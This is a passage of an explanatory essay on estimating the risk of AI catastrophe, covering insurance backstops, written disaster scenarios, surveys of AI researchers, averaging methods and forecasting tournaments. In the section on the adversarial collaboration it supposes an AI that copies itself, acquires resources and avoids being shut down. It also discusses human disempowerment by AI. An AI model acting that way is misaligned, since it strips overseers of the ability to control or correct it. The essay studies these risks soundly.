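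Insurers are particularly worried that AI losses could come all at once, as when one storm damages many insured buildings. An insurer might try to avoid this by covering clients that use different AI providers. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports a warning from researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even then. For example, different providers' models could share a weakness that an attacker exploits in all of them.

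Bradley argues that some rare and extremely damaging events may be uninsurable unless the public sector takes on part of the risk. Governments have done this for terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering it, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers must offer the cover, and the federal government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, until the industry's total losses for the year reach $100 billion.

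A backstop of this kind lets insurers sell cover without an agreed probability, because it limits their losses if they are wrong. A similar programme for AI could work for a large cyberattack or a power grid failure, whose costs a government could spread over many years. It would need rules on which losses counted as AI losses, and it would be no use against extinction. It would also leave the government to estimate the risk. If the insurers paid nothing for the backstop, neither they nor the AI companies they cover would have much reason to find out how large the risk was.

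### Putting numbers on written disasters

The terrorism programme also provides a model for estimating AI risks. The US Treasury sends insurers detailed descriptions of hypothetical attacks and asks what they would cost. In one, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes in central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The Treasury specifies the street corner, the size of the bomb and the direction of the wind. Each insurer estimates its own losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

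Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing the same for advanced AI, but with underwriters estimating probabilities as well as losses. An agency, which could be a public body, a non-profit or an insurer, would write a detailed disaster scenario. In one of their examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. A group of underwriters would estimate the scenario's yearly chance and its cost, taking account of any real incidents. The agency would combine their answers into an overall risk estimate, publish it with the scenario, and then repeat the process with a new scenario.

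Carpenter and colleagues want to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that can happen. They divide possible disasters into those people have observed, those people have imagined, and those known only to God. Each new scenario moves a disaster from the third group to the second, where someone can price it.

Suppose a scenario has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, for an expected loss of $50 million a year. In the mathematical model, an analyst who relies on past events notices such a risk only some of the time. With a one-in-five chance of noticing this one, the analyst would count only $10 million of the expected loss on average. The model therefore shows that writing scenarios improves the estimate, but it assumes that the underwriters' figures are right on average. That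 assumption is in doubt because underwriters learn from claims, and imagined disasters produce none.

The proposal's best feature is that one group writes the scenarios and another prices them. People who invent a disaster may come to believe in it, but an underwriter can read the same scenario and give it a probability close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues consider what would happen if the underwriters were also too anxious. One inflated estimate could push the total past the point at which a regulator would halt an AI system. This is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

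A more practical difficulty is that underwriters need details to estimate a loss, yet every added detail makes the exact scenario less probable. The chance of a bomb on that Atlanta corner at that hour is practically zero, but a government needs to know the chance of any similar attack. Someone has to decide how many such attacks the scenario represents, and that decision could affect the estimate more than the underwriters' skill does. The Treasury avoids the problem by asking only about losses. Carpenter and colleagues leave open which details matter for judging frequency.

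Nobody has tried the full procedure on AI, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best test is to run it. Even a long series of scenarios would leave out disasters that no one had imagined. They warn that working through many scenarios may make an analyst overconfident and lead them to underestimate the risk from those left out.

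## What surveys of AI researchers record, and how extreme answers enter the average

Journalists tend to report that AI researchers put the chance of AI destroying or permanently disempowering humanity at either 5%, the median answer, or 16%, the mean. Both figures summarize the answers that 1,321 researchers gave to the same question in autumn 2023.

### Newer surveys

Researchers have run newer surveys, but with different questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Someone could hold this policy view whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 2% or 60%.

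A 2026 study by MIT and the University of Queensland collected probabilities for 24 kinds of risk. According to MIT Sloan, experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody takes further precautions, and five of them even with cost-effective precautions. The period was the next five years (University of Queensland, 2026). "Catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable harm, which is far short of extinction. Adding the 18 figures would not give the overall chance of a catastrophe, because the risks overlap. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always struck together.

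A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they do not seem to be concerned. This need not contradict the 2023 figures, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may still worry more about other harms.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, repeated it in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The 2023 answers therefore remain the best large set of researchers' own probabilities of extinction, although they predate three years of rapid progress. A paper's date can also make its answers look more recent than they are. For example, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports answers collected in 2012 and 2013.

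### The 2023 survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), about 20,000 people, and paid those who took part. About 15% did.

Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. Almost all of them estimated the chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and the median was 5%. Almost all also answered one of three versions of a second question, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

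| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The medians have been stable, with none below 5% for any version of these questions in 2016, 2022 or 2023.

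### Why the mean is three times the median

Half of the researchers answered 5% or less to the first version of the question, so their answers contribute at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%. The other half contributes at least 13.7 points, so its average answer is at least 27%. The mean therefore depends mostly on how high the answers in that half are.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the 1,321 answers, which ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. So at least one researcher in twenty, or about 66 people, answered 0% or a number that rounds to it. At most one in twenty answered above 70%, so fewer than one in twenty can have answered above 90%.

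Those two small groups have very different effects. The top twentieth of answers adds between 3.5 and 5 points to the mean, which is between a fifth and a third of the total. The bottom twentieth adds nothing, and would add almost nothing if every one of those people had said 0.1% instead of 0. The averaging rules described earlier give these results:

| Rule | Result for the 1,321 answers |
|---|---|
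| Median | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 16.2% |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom 5% | between 12.4% and 14.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | undefined, because the answers include both 0% and 100% |

The trimmed mean is given as a range because the dropped answers at the top average somewhere between 70% and 100%. Trimming therefore lowers the mean by only two to four points, which leaves it more than double the median. A few extreme answers can't explain that gap, because many researchers gave answers such as 20%, 30% or 50%.

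Analysts can replace answers of 0 with a small floor value before taking the geometric mean of odds. Lowering that floor from 0.1% to one in a million cuts the pooled odds by 29% if 5% of researchers answered 0, and by half if 10% did.

An insurance policy that pays 100 million if the event happens has an expected loss of 16.2 million using the mean answer and 5 million using the median. Using the mean treats each researcher as equally likely to be right, which is hard to defend for those who answered 0% and 100%, since they can't both have good reasons.

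### What people mean by zero

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. It correctly adds that this does not affect the median and barely affects the mean. But the difference greatly affects the geometric mean of odds. If a tenth of the researchers wrote 1% but meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the arithmetic mean by 0.1 percentage points and cut the geometric mean of odds by 60%.

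People may also write a middling number when they mean a tiny one, because a request for a percentage makes them think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. An experiment linked to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest held in 2022, provides some evidence for this. Some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of participants who answered in the ordinary way.

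AI Impacts doubts that this affects its results much. Someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. It also wouldn't make sense to treat the 5% answers as confused while taking the many answers of 10% and 50% at face value. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more time to notice how small a probability can be, gave similar or slightly higher figures than those who hadn't.

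These are good replies, but they don't show which format better reflects what people believe. The lightning example may have pulled answers down, just as the percentage scale may push them up. If one change of format can move an answer by a factor of a million, most people probably had no firm probability in mind before being asked.

### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted did not reply. If their answers would have averaged 5%, the mean for everyone contacted would be 6.7% instead of 16.2%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

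Katja Grace, who leads the survey, guessed that worried researchers were "very slightly" more likely to reply, in a discussion of the 2022 round, *How bad a future do ML researchers expect*. AI Impacts has since tried to show that the effect is small. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so specialists in AI safety made up at most about a tenth of the sample. Respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" had the same median as everyone else, 5%. There is also a known bias in the opposite direction, because people who had studied for their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who did gave higher medians.

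That is a strong defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean, because the top 5% of answers contribute up to a third of the mean, and a group making up 10% of the sample could have given many of those answers. Still, if half of the answers above 70% were there only because worried people were keener to reply, removing them would lower the mean by only about two percentage points.

Other surveys had lower response rates. AI Impacts puts the London survey's at 4%, and Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), had a rate of about 10%. Field also found that many machine learning experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety. A near-certain answer from such an expert, in either direction, may not rest on any argument about catastrophe, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of argument failure.

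The audience affects the results far more when people choose to attend. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put nearly the same question to people at a Harvard talk by Soares on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 answered both before and after the talk. Their median was 50% beforehand, ten times that of the AI researchers, and 70% afterwards. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that this audience selected itself. They had also told attendees to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded.

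Respondents chose one of seven ranges instead of giving a number, and the average counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. "Under 5%", which was labelled "very unlikely or impossible", became 2.5%, and "above 95%" became 97.5%. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% would have entered the average as 2.5%, more than 250 times his figure. Yampolskiy's 99.99% would have entered as 97.5%, which lowers the odds of catastrophe from 9,999:1 to 39:1. If every respondent had thought catastrophe impossible, the average would still have been 2.5%.

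Lists of famous people's estimates have the worst selection bias, because people get onto them by saying something quotable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven such estimates, from LeCun's to Yampolskiy's, which it gives as 99.9%. If each range is replaced by its midpoint and each limit by its stated value (so "above 80%" becomes 80%), the arithmetic mean is 41%, the geometric mean of odds is 36% and the median is 20%. Using Yampolskiy's 99.99% instead would raise the geometric mean of odds by five points, to 41%.

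### Wording, time spans and definitions

The second question in the AI Impacts table asks about extinction through losing control of AI, so its probability can't be higher than that of extinction from AI by any route. Yet its median answer was 10%, against 5% for the broader question, and its mean was 19.4%, against 16.2%. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person to one version, and if the answers to both were about equally spread out, chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. Naming a cause probably makes the disaster easier to picture. Friedman's officials were similarly inconsistent when their answers to opposite statements added up to 110%.

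The 100-year limit had less effect. The mean was 14.4% with the limit and 16.2% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Either researchers expect most of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the time span.

Public statements by individuals vary much more in the periods and conditions they cover. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some from the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Hubinger's figure was above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At a constant yearly rate, 70% in three years is about 33% a year, while 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, so a sevenfold difference becomes a factor of more than 30. Irving's figure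 can't be converted to a yearly rate without a period. An average of the three would not estimate the risk over any particular period or under any particular set of conditions.

People who answer the same question can have different events in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that its phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes it unclear how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. A life insurer and a political scientist would want separate estimates for deaths and disempowerment.

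A survey's organisers can also misreport their own question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of LEAP, its expert panel on AI, to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first published this as the probability of the scenario, then changed its report after a reader objected (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*). The difference matters most for people with extreme views. An expert who is certain that rapid progress won't happen, but expects a fifth of the panel to say that it did, should answer 20%.

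### Opinions copied from one another

Even a large survey is weaker evidence than it seems if the respondents got their answers from one another. This may have happened in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of AI safety researchers. Its estimates were higher than those of comparable surveys, and Rob Bensinger, who ran it, suggested that respondents who followed the online debate might have anchored on the numbers there. They might also have wanted to please him, since they knew he thought the risk was high.

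After about an hour of talk and questions at the Harvard event, 35 of the 89 people had changed their answers, 29 of them upwards, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers moved the most. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down. The audience also became more confident. Some of that change may have been sensible, because the audience had heard real arguments, but an analyst shouldn't count the 29 people who moved up as separate evidence, since they had all heard the same speaker.

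### Froolow's 1.6%

People who worry about AI more than most researchers do have also produced much lower totals, depending on the arithmetic. In the 2022 essay *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, Effective Altruism Forum writer Froolow re-analysed estimates from that community. Following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Froolow broke the route to catastrophe into steps, such as whether people will have strong reasons to build powerful AI agents and whether the agents will be hard to align with human aims. Carlsmith had multiplied one probability for each step. Froolow instead had a computer draw an answer for each step at random from the full spread of the community's answers, multiply them and repeat the process many times. This produced a distribution of possible risks whose geometric mean of odds was about 1.6%.

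A small example shows why the figure is so low. Suppose there are three steps, and half of the experts give each step 10% while the other half give it 90%. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps at 90% | Combinations | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The geometric mean of odds across the eight is 3.2%. One low answer in the chain makes the whole product small, so most combinations of answers imply a fairly low risk, and the geometric mean describes those typical cases.

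Critics of the essay objected that Froolow's own distribution implied a higher figure. Since only one combination can be true, the arithmetic mean is the right average, and in the example it is 12.5%, almost four times the geometric mean. The critics are right for anyone who has to set a premium or a budget. If the eight combinations were eight insurance policies, each paying 100 million, the insurer should expect to pay 100 million in total, but it would set aside only about 26 million if it used the geometric mean. Froolow's distribution is still useful because it shows that most of the risk comes from a minority of possible worlds, so research that reveals which kind we live in would be valuable.

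The forecasting group Samotsvety drops its members' highest and lowest answers before it pools the rest. Doing the same to the eight combinations in the example lowers the geometric mean of odds only from 3.2% to 2.8%, but it lowers the arithmetic mean from 12.5% to 4.5%, because the highest combination held almost three-quarters of the risk. Trimming makes sense for a small group of forecasters who have discussed a question, since an extreme answer may well be a mistake. But when the answers form a distribution of possible worlds, the insurer needs to know about the extreme case.

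Drawing each step separately also ignores that a person who gives one step 90% often gives the others 90% too. If the experts in the example were consistent in this way, half would put the risk at 72.9% and half at 0.1%, and the arithmetic mean would be 36.5%. Separate draws add mixed opinions that none of them would hold, which lowers the total in the example.

### What 241 language models answered

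In November 2026 Kauk put the first AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, repeating every query five times. Each model gave a probability, a 90% confidence range, and a short explanation.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
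| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models' median and mean answers are almost equal because there is no long tail of high answers to raise the mean. If the 241 answers were independent, the margin of error on their mean would be about ±0.6 points. An insurer who saw 241 experts agree this closely might consider the question almost settled.

Kauk rejects that reading. Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes news reports about the AI Impacts survey and the public estimates of people like Hinton. In their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time. Developers also use similar methods to shape how models answer on sensitive subjects. The agreement may therefore show only that the models reflect the same human opinions. Adding the models' answers to the researchers' would partly count the researchers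 twice.

Suppose half of the variance in the models' errors came from such a shared source. Then 241 answers would carry about as much information as two independent ones, and a thousand more models would add almost none. The narrow spread can't reveal the problem, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction.

Some of the differences between models are harder to explain as copying. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, and price is a rough guide to capability. Letting models reason for longer barely changed their estimates but raised the upper end of their ranges. Newer models agreed more closely with one another than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher. Kauk concludes that the data fit the idea that more capable models might have information about their own abilities, but don't establish it. The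 newer models may just share more training data. One way to find out would be to train a model on text with the published estimates removed and ask it the same question.

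## What forecasting tournaments show about the people with extreme views on AI

AI Impacts' respondents could answer 0 or 100 and go on to the next question, but the 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent months on their estimates, argued about them in teams and could win money for good ones. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is one of the researchers, ran the tournament from June to October 2022. Eighty participants were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats or other dangers to humanity, and 89 were superforecasters. Some of the questions now have known answers, so the institute can check how accurate the people with high and low estimates of AI risk were on other matters.

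### Four months of argument

Participants refined their forecasts and written reasons over four stages, in discussion with a team. The organisers gave prizes for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) call ordinary tournaments ill-suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. A forecast about 2100, for example, cannot be checked in time to award a prize in 2022. The organisers of the 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, scoring higher the closer these predictions were. Someone with an extreme view could still score well by knowing how far it was from the other forecasts.

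The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the medians of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
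| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The two groups' estimates of extinction by 2030 differ by only about 0.02 percentage points, but the experts' figure is 200 times the superforecasters'. Neither group treated the danger as negligible. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity.

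The experts were not a random sample of their fields. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long worried about human extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed probably cared more about the subject than their colleagues did.

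### From zero to 92%

The medians don't show the enormous disagreement within the groups. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted the individual answers on extinction from AI by 2100 into yearly rates. Converted back to the whole period, the highest of the 163 answers was about 92% and the lowest above zero was about one in 100 billion. Without the top and bottom 5%, the non-zero answers still ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

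Seven people answered exactly 0%, six of them superforecasters, and nobody answered 100%. Practice at forecasting evidently doesn't stop people from breaking Cromwell's rule.

Grilo calls the zeros nonsensical, assumes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low", and leaves them out. The mean of the remaining yearly rates is 22 times their geometric mean of odds. If the seven forecasters who answered zero had given the lowest non-zero answer instead, the geometric mean would be less than half as large. The institute avoids the problem by reporting medians.

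### Extreme about 2100, ordinary about the near future

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind.

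Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the outcome is unlikely to embarrass them. That would explain why the worried participants made extreme forecasts only about distant years. But their view itself would also explain it, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems that nobody has built yet has no reason to make unusual forecasts about 2024.

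The participants' misjudgement of other people's forecasts is harder to defend, because they had spent months reading one another's reasons. This error also matters for anyone who treats agreement as evidence, as Yampolskiy does when he adds a nine for each person who shares his fears. Someone who overestimates how common a view is will count too much support for it.

Participants who were better at predicting others' answers, as measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower risks themselves. Among the top fifth of reciprocal scorers, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters and 3% for all experts. However, only five experts were in that fifth. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better at reciprocal scoring only because they were better at predicting one another. They are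 a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts for years, so a high score may show familiarity with other superforecasters' views rather than skill at predicting the future.

The tournament's format may have made it harder for participants to persuade each other. One participant, commenting on the institute's announcement, recalled that feedback on a forecast usually took more than a week to arrive, by which time the reasoning behind the forecast had been forgotten. Another doubted that written comment threads suited such a complicated subject.

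### One in 20 or one in 15 million

Alongside the tournament, the institute ran the wording experiment described earlier, using members of the public. People who answered as a percentage gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples of rare events, gave a median of about one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The gap between an unusually worried tournament participant and an unusually calm one was smaller, at about 400,000-fold.

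Commenters on the institute's announcement disagreed about whether the examples or the answer format was to blame. One proposed testing this by giving some people rare events as percentages and others common events as odds.

An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to switching between odds and percentages. That is plausible, but a commenter pointed out that even an effect a hundred times weaker than the one on the public would still change the experts' answers by a factor of thousands. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* lists finding better ways to elicit low probabilities as one of the institute's research aims.

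One in 15 million and 5% may therefore both mean "very unlikely", expressed on different scales. For a policy that pays 100 million, the expected loss is 5 million if the probability is 5% and about 7 if it is one in 15 million. Under Bradley's rule, an insurer who could not tell which answer to trust would have to base the price on the 5%.

### The 2025 scores

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. These questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individually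 they did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

The AI questions produced the biggest surprises. Three were about how well language models would do on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

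| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters were wrong in the same direction on all four questions. All four depended on how fast AI improved, so it is safer to treat them as roughly one piece of evidence, which favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. If the questions were independent, the results would be about 65 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'.

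The experts' habit of expecting rapid change, which helped their forecasts on AI, made their forecasts on climate technology worse. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress matters for their estimates of AI risk, because those estimates depended on progress. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median of 1% for human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070, up from their earlier 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6%. The later question asked about extinction without naming a cause, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the superforecasters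 remained well below the experts even when both groups assumed that powerful AI would come, so their different views on the speed of progress explain only part of their disagreement about risk.

People's accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Following the better forecasters therefore doesn't settle the argument. Skill on short-term questions may be unrelated to skill at judging the risk of extinction, or 38 questions, many of them about things that predictably did not happen, may be too few to reveal a link.

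### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute ran a more concentrated version of the argument, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by members of the effective altruism movement. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

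The sceptics and the concerned group estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The concerned group moved much more in percentage points, but the two groups' odds changed by similar proportions, with the sceptics' rising by a fifth and the concerned group's falling by a quarter. The concerned group's odds were still about 200 times the sceptics'. The arguments may not explain all of that movement, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

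Rosenberg and colleagues checked whether the groups disagreed because they misunderstood each other, and found that each could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The two groups disagreed about what would happen afterwards: how long AI would take to go far beyond people in everything that matters, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

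These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began with what happened to many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use for forecasting. In the argument-failure formula, the sceptics were assuming a high chance that such an argument fails and a low fallback probability if it does.

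The participants looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. A finding that AI had these abilities would worry the sceptics, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned group. Both groups also said they would learn a great deal from seeing their own peers change their minds, so views within each group are not independent.

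The disagreement nearly disappeared over a longer period and with a broader definition of disaster. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing extinction, halving the population or making human life very bad in the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%, so the ratio between their odds was about 1.6 instead of 200. Changing only the severity also affected the estimates. The typical sceptic gave a 1% chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, eight times the figure for a permanent catastrophe, while the typical concerned participant gave 32%.

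Many of the sceptics considered their own figures worryingly high, though an outsider who heard only "0.12%" would probably call them unconcerned. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The study is small, and the institute picked participants because they disagreed, so the medians don't show how common either view is.

### The institute's newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month or so for its LEAP panel. In May and June 2026 it asked, as in 2022, about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. *Automating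 Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), also from the institute, adds the experts' median forecasts without a scenario, along with forecasts from four leading AI models.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

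The 2022 experts put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. This panel's estimate of 5% is less than half that, although AI has improved faster than the 2022 experts expected. The most likely reason is that the institute recruited different people, and many of LEAP's experts do not work on catastrophic risk. Even if progress is rapid, the typical expert sees a 90% chance that no such catastrophe occurs this century.

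Superforecasters have moved towards the experts on AI's capabilities, and on some questions have passed them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how important AI will be as a technology in 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The typical superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the typical expert does. Superforecasters also gave a 70% chance, against the experts' 62%, that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage.

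Superforecasters changed their minds about AI capabilities when new evidence came in, so their low estimates in 2022 did not reflect a settled habit of dismissing AI. The published results do not show whether they have also raised their estimates of extinction risk.

The four AI models are a weaker check on the experts than they might seem because, like the 241 models that Kauk questioned, they probably learned from published human estimates. Their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. One model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark in July 2026, but that benchmark consists of questions whose answers arrive soon enough to score.

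### From scored questions to one event decades away

Nobody has shown that accuracy on short-range questions carries over to a single event decades away. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises the same problem for AI forecasters, which now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. It is still unknown how quickly their accuracy falls on other kinds of question. Reciprocal scoring doesn't solve the problem, because it measures agreement with other forecasters, who may all be wrong.

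Waiting will not settle the disagreement either. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the experts put it at 3%. Survival to 2100 is only 1.027 times as probable on the superforecasters' figure, so it would raise the odds in their favour by less than 3%. Survival until 2030 would raise them by about 0.02%. The two sides of the adversarial collaboration were further apart, with final figures of 0.12% and 20%, but even there survival to 2100 would raise the sceptics' odds of being right by only a quarter.

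Questions about steps on the way to catastrophe can provide earlier evidence about which group is more accurate. One tournament question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one. But it would be evidence about how fast AI is progressing, and the adversarial collaboration found that people who agree on the pace of progress can give estimates of the danger that differ 200-fold.

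## Testing the claims that AI catastrophe is impossible or inevitable

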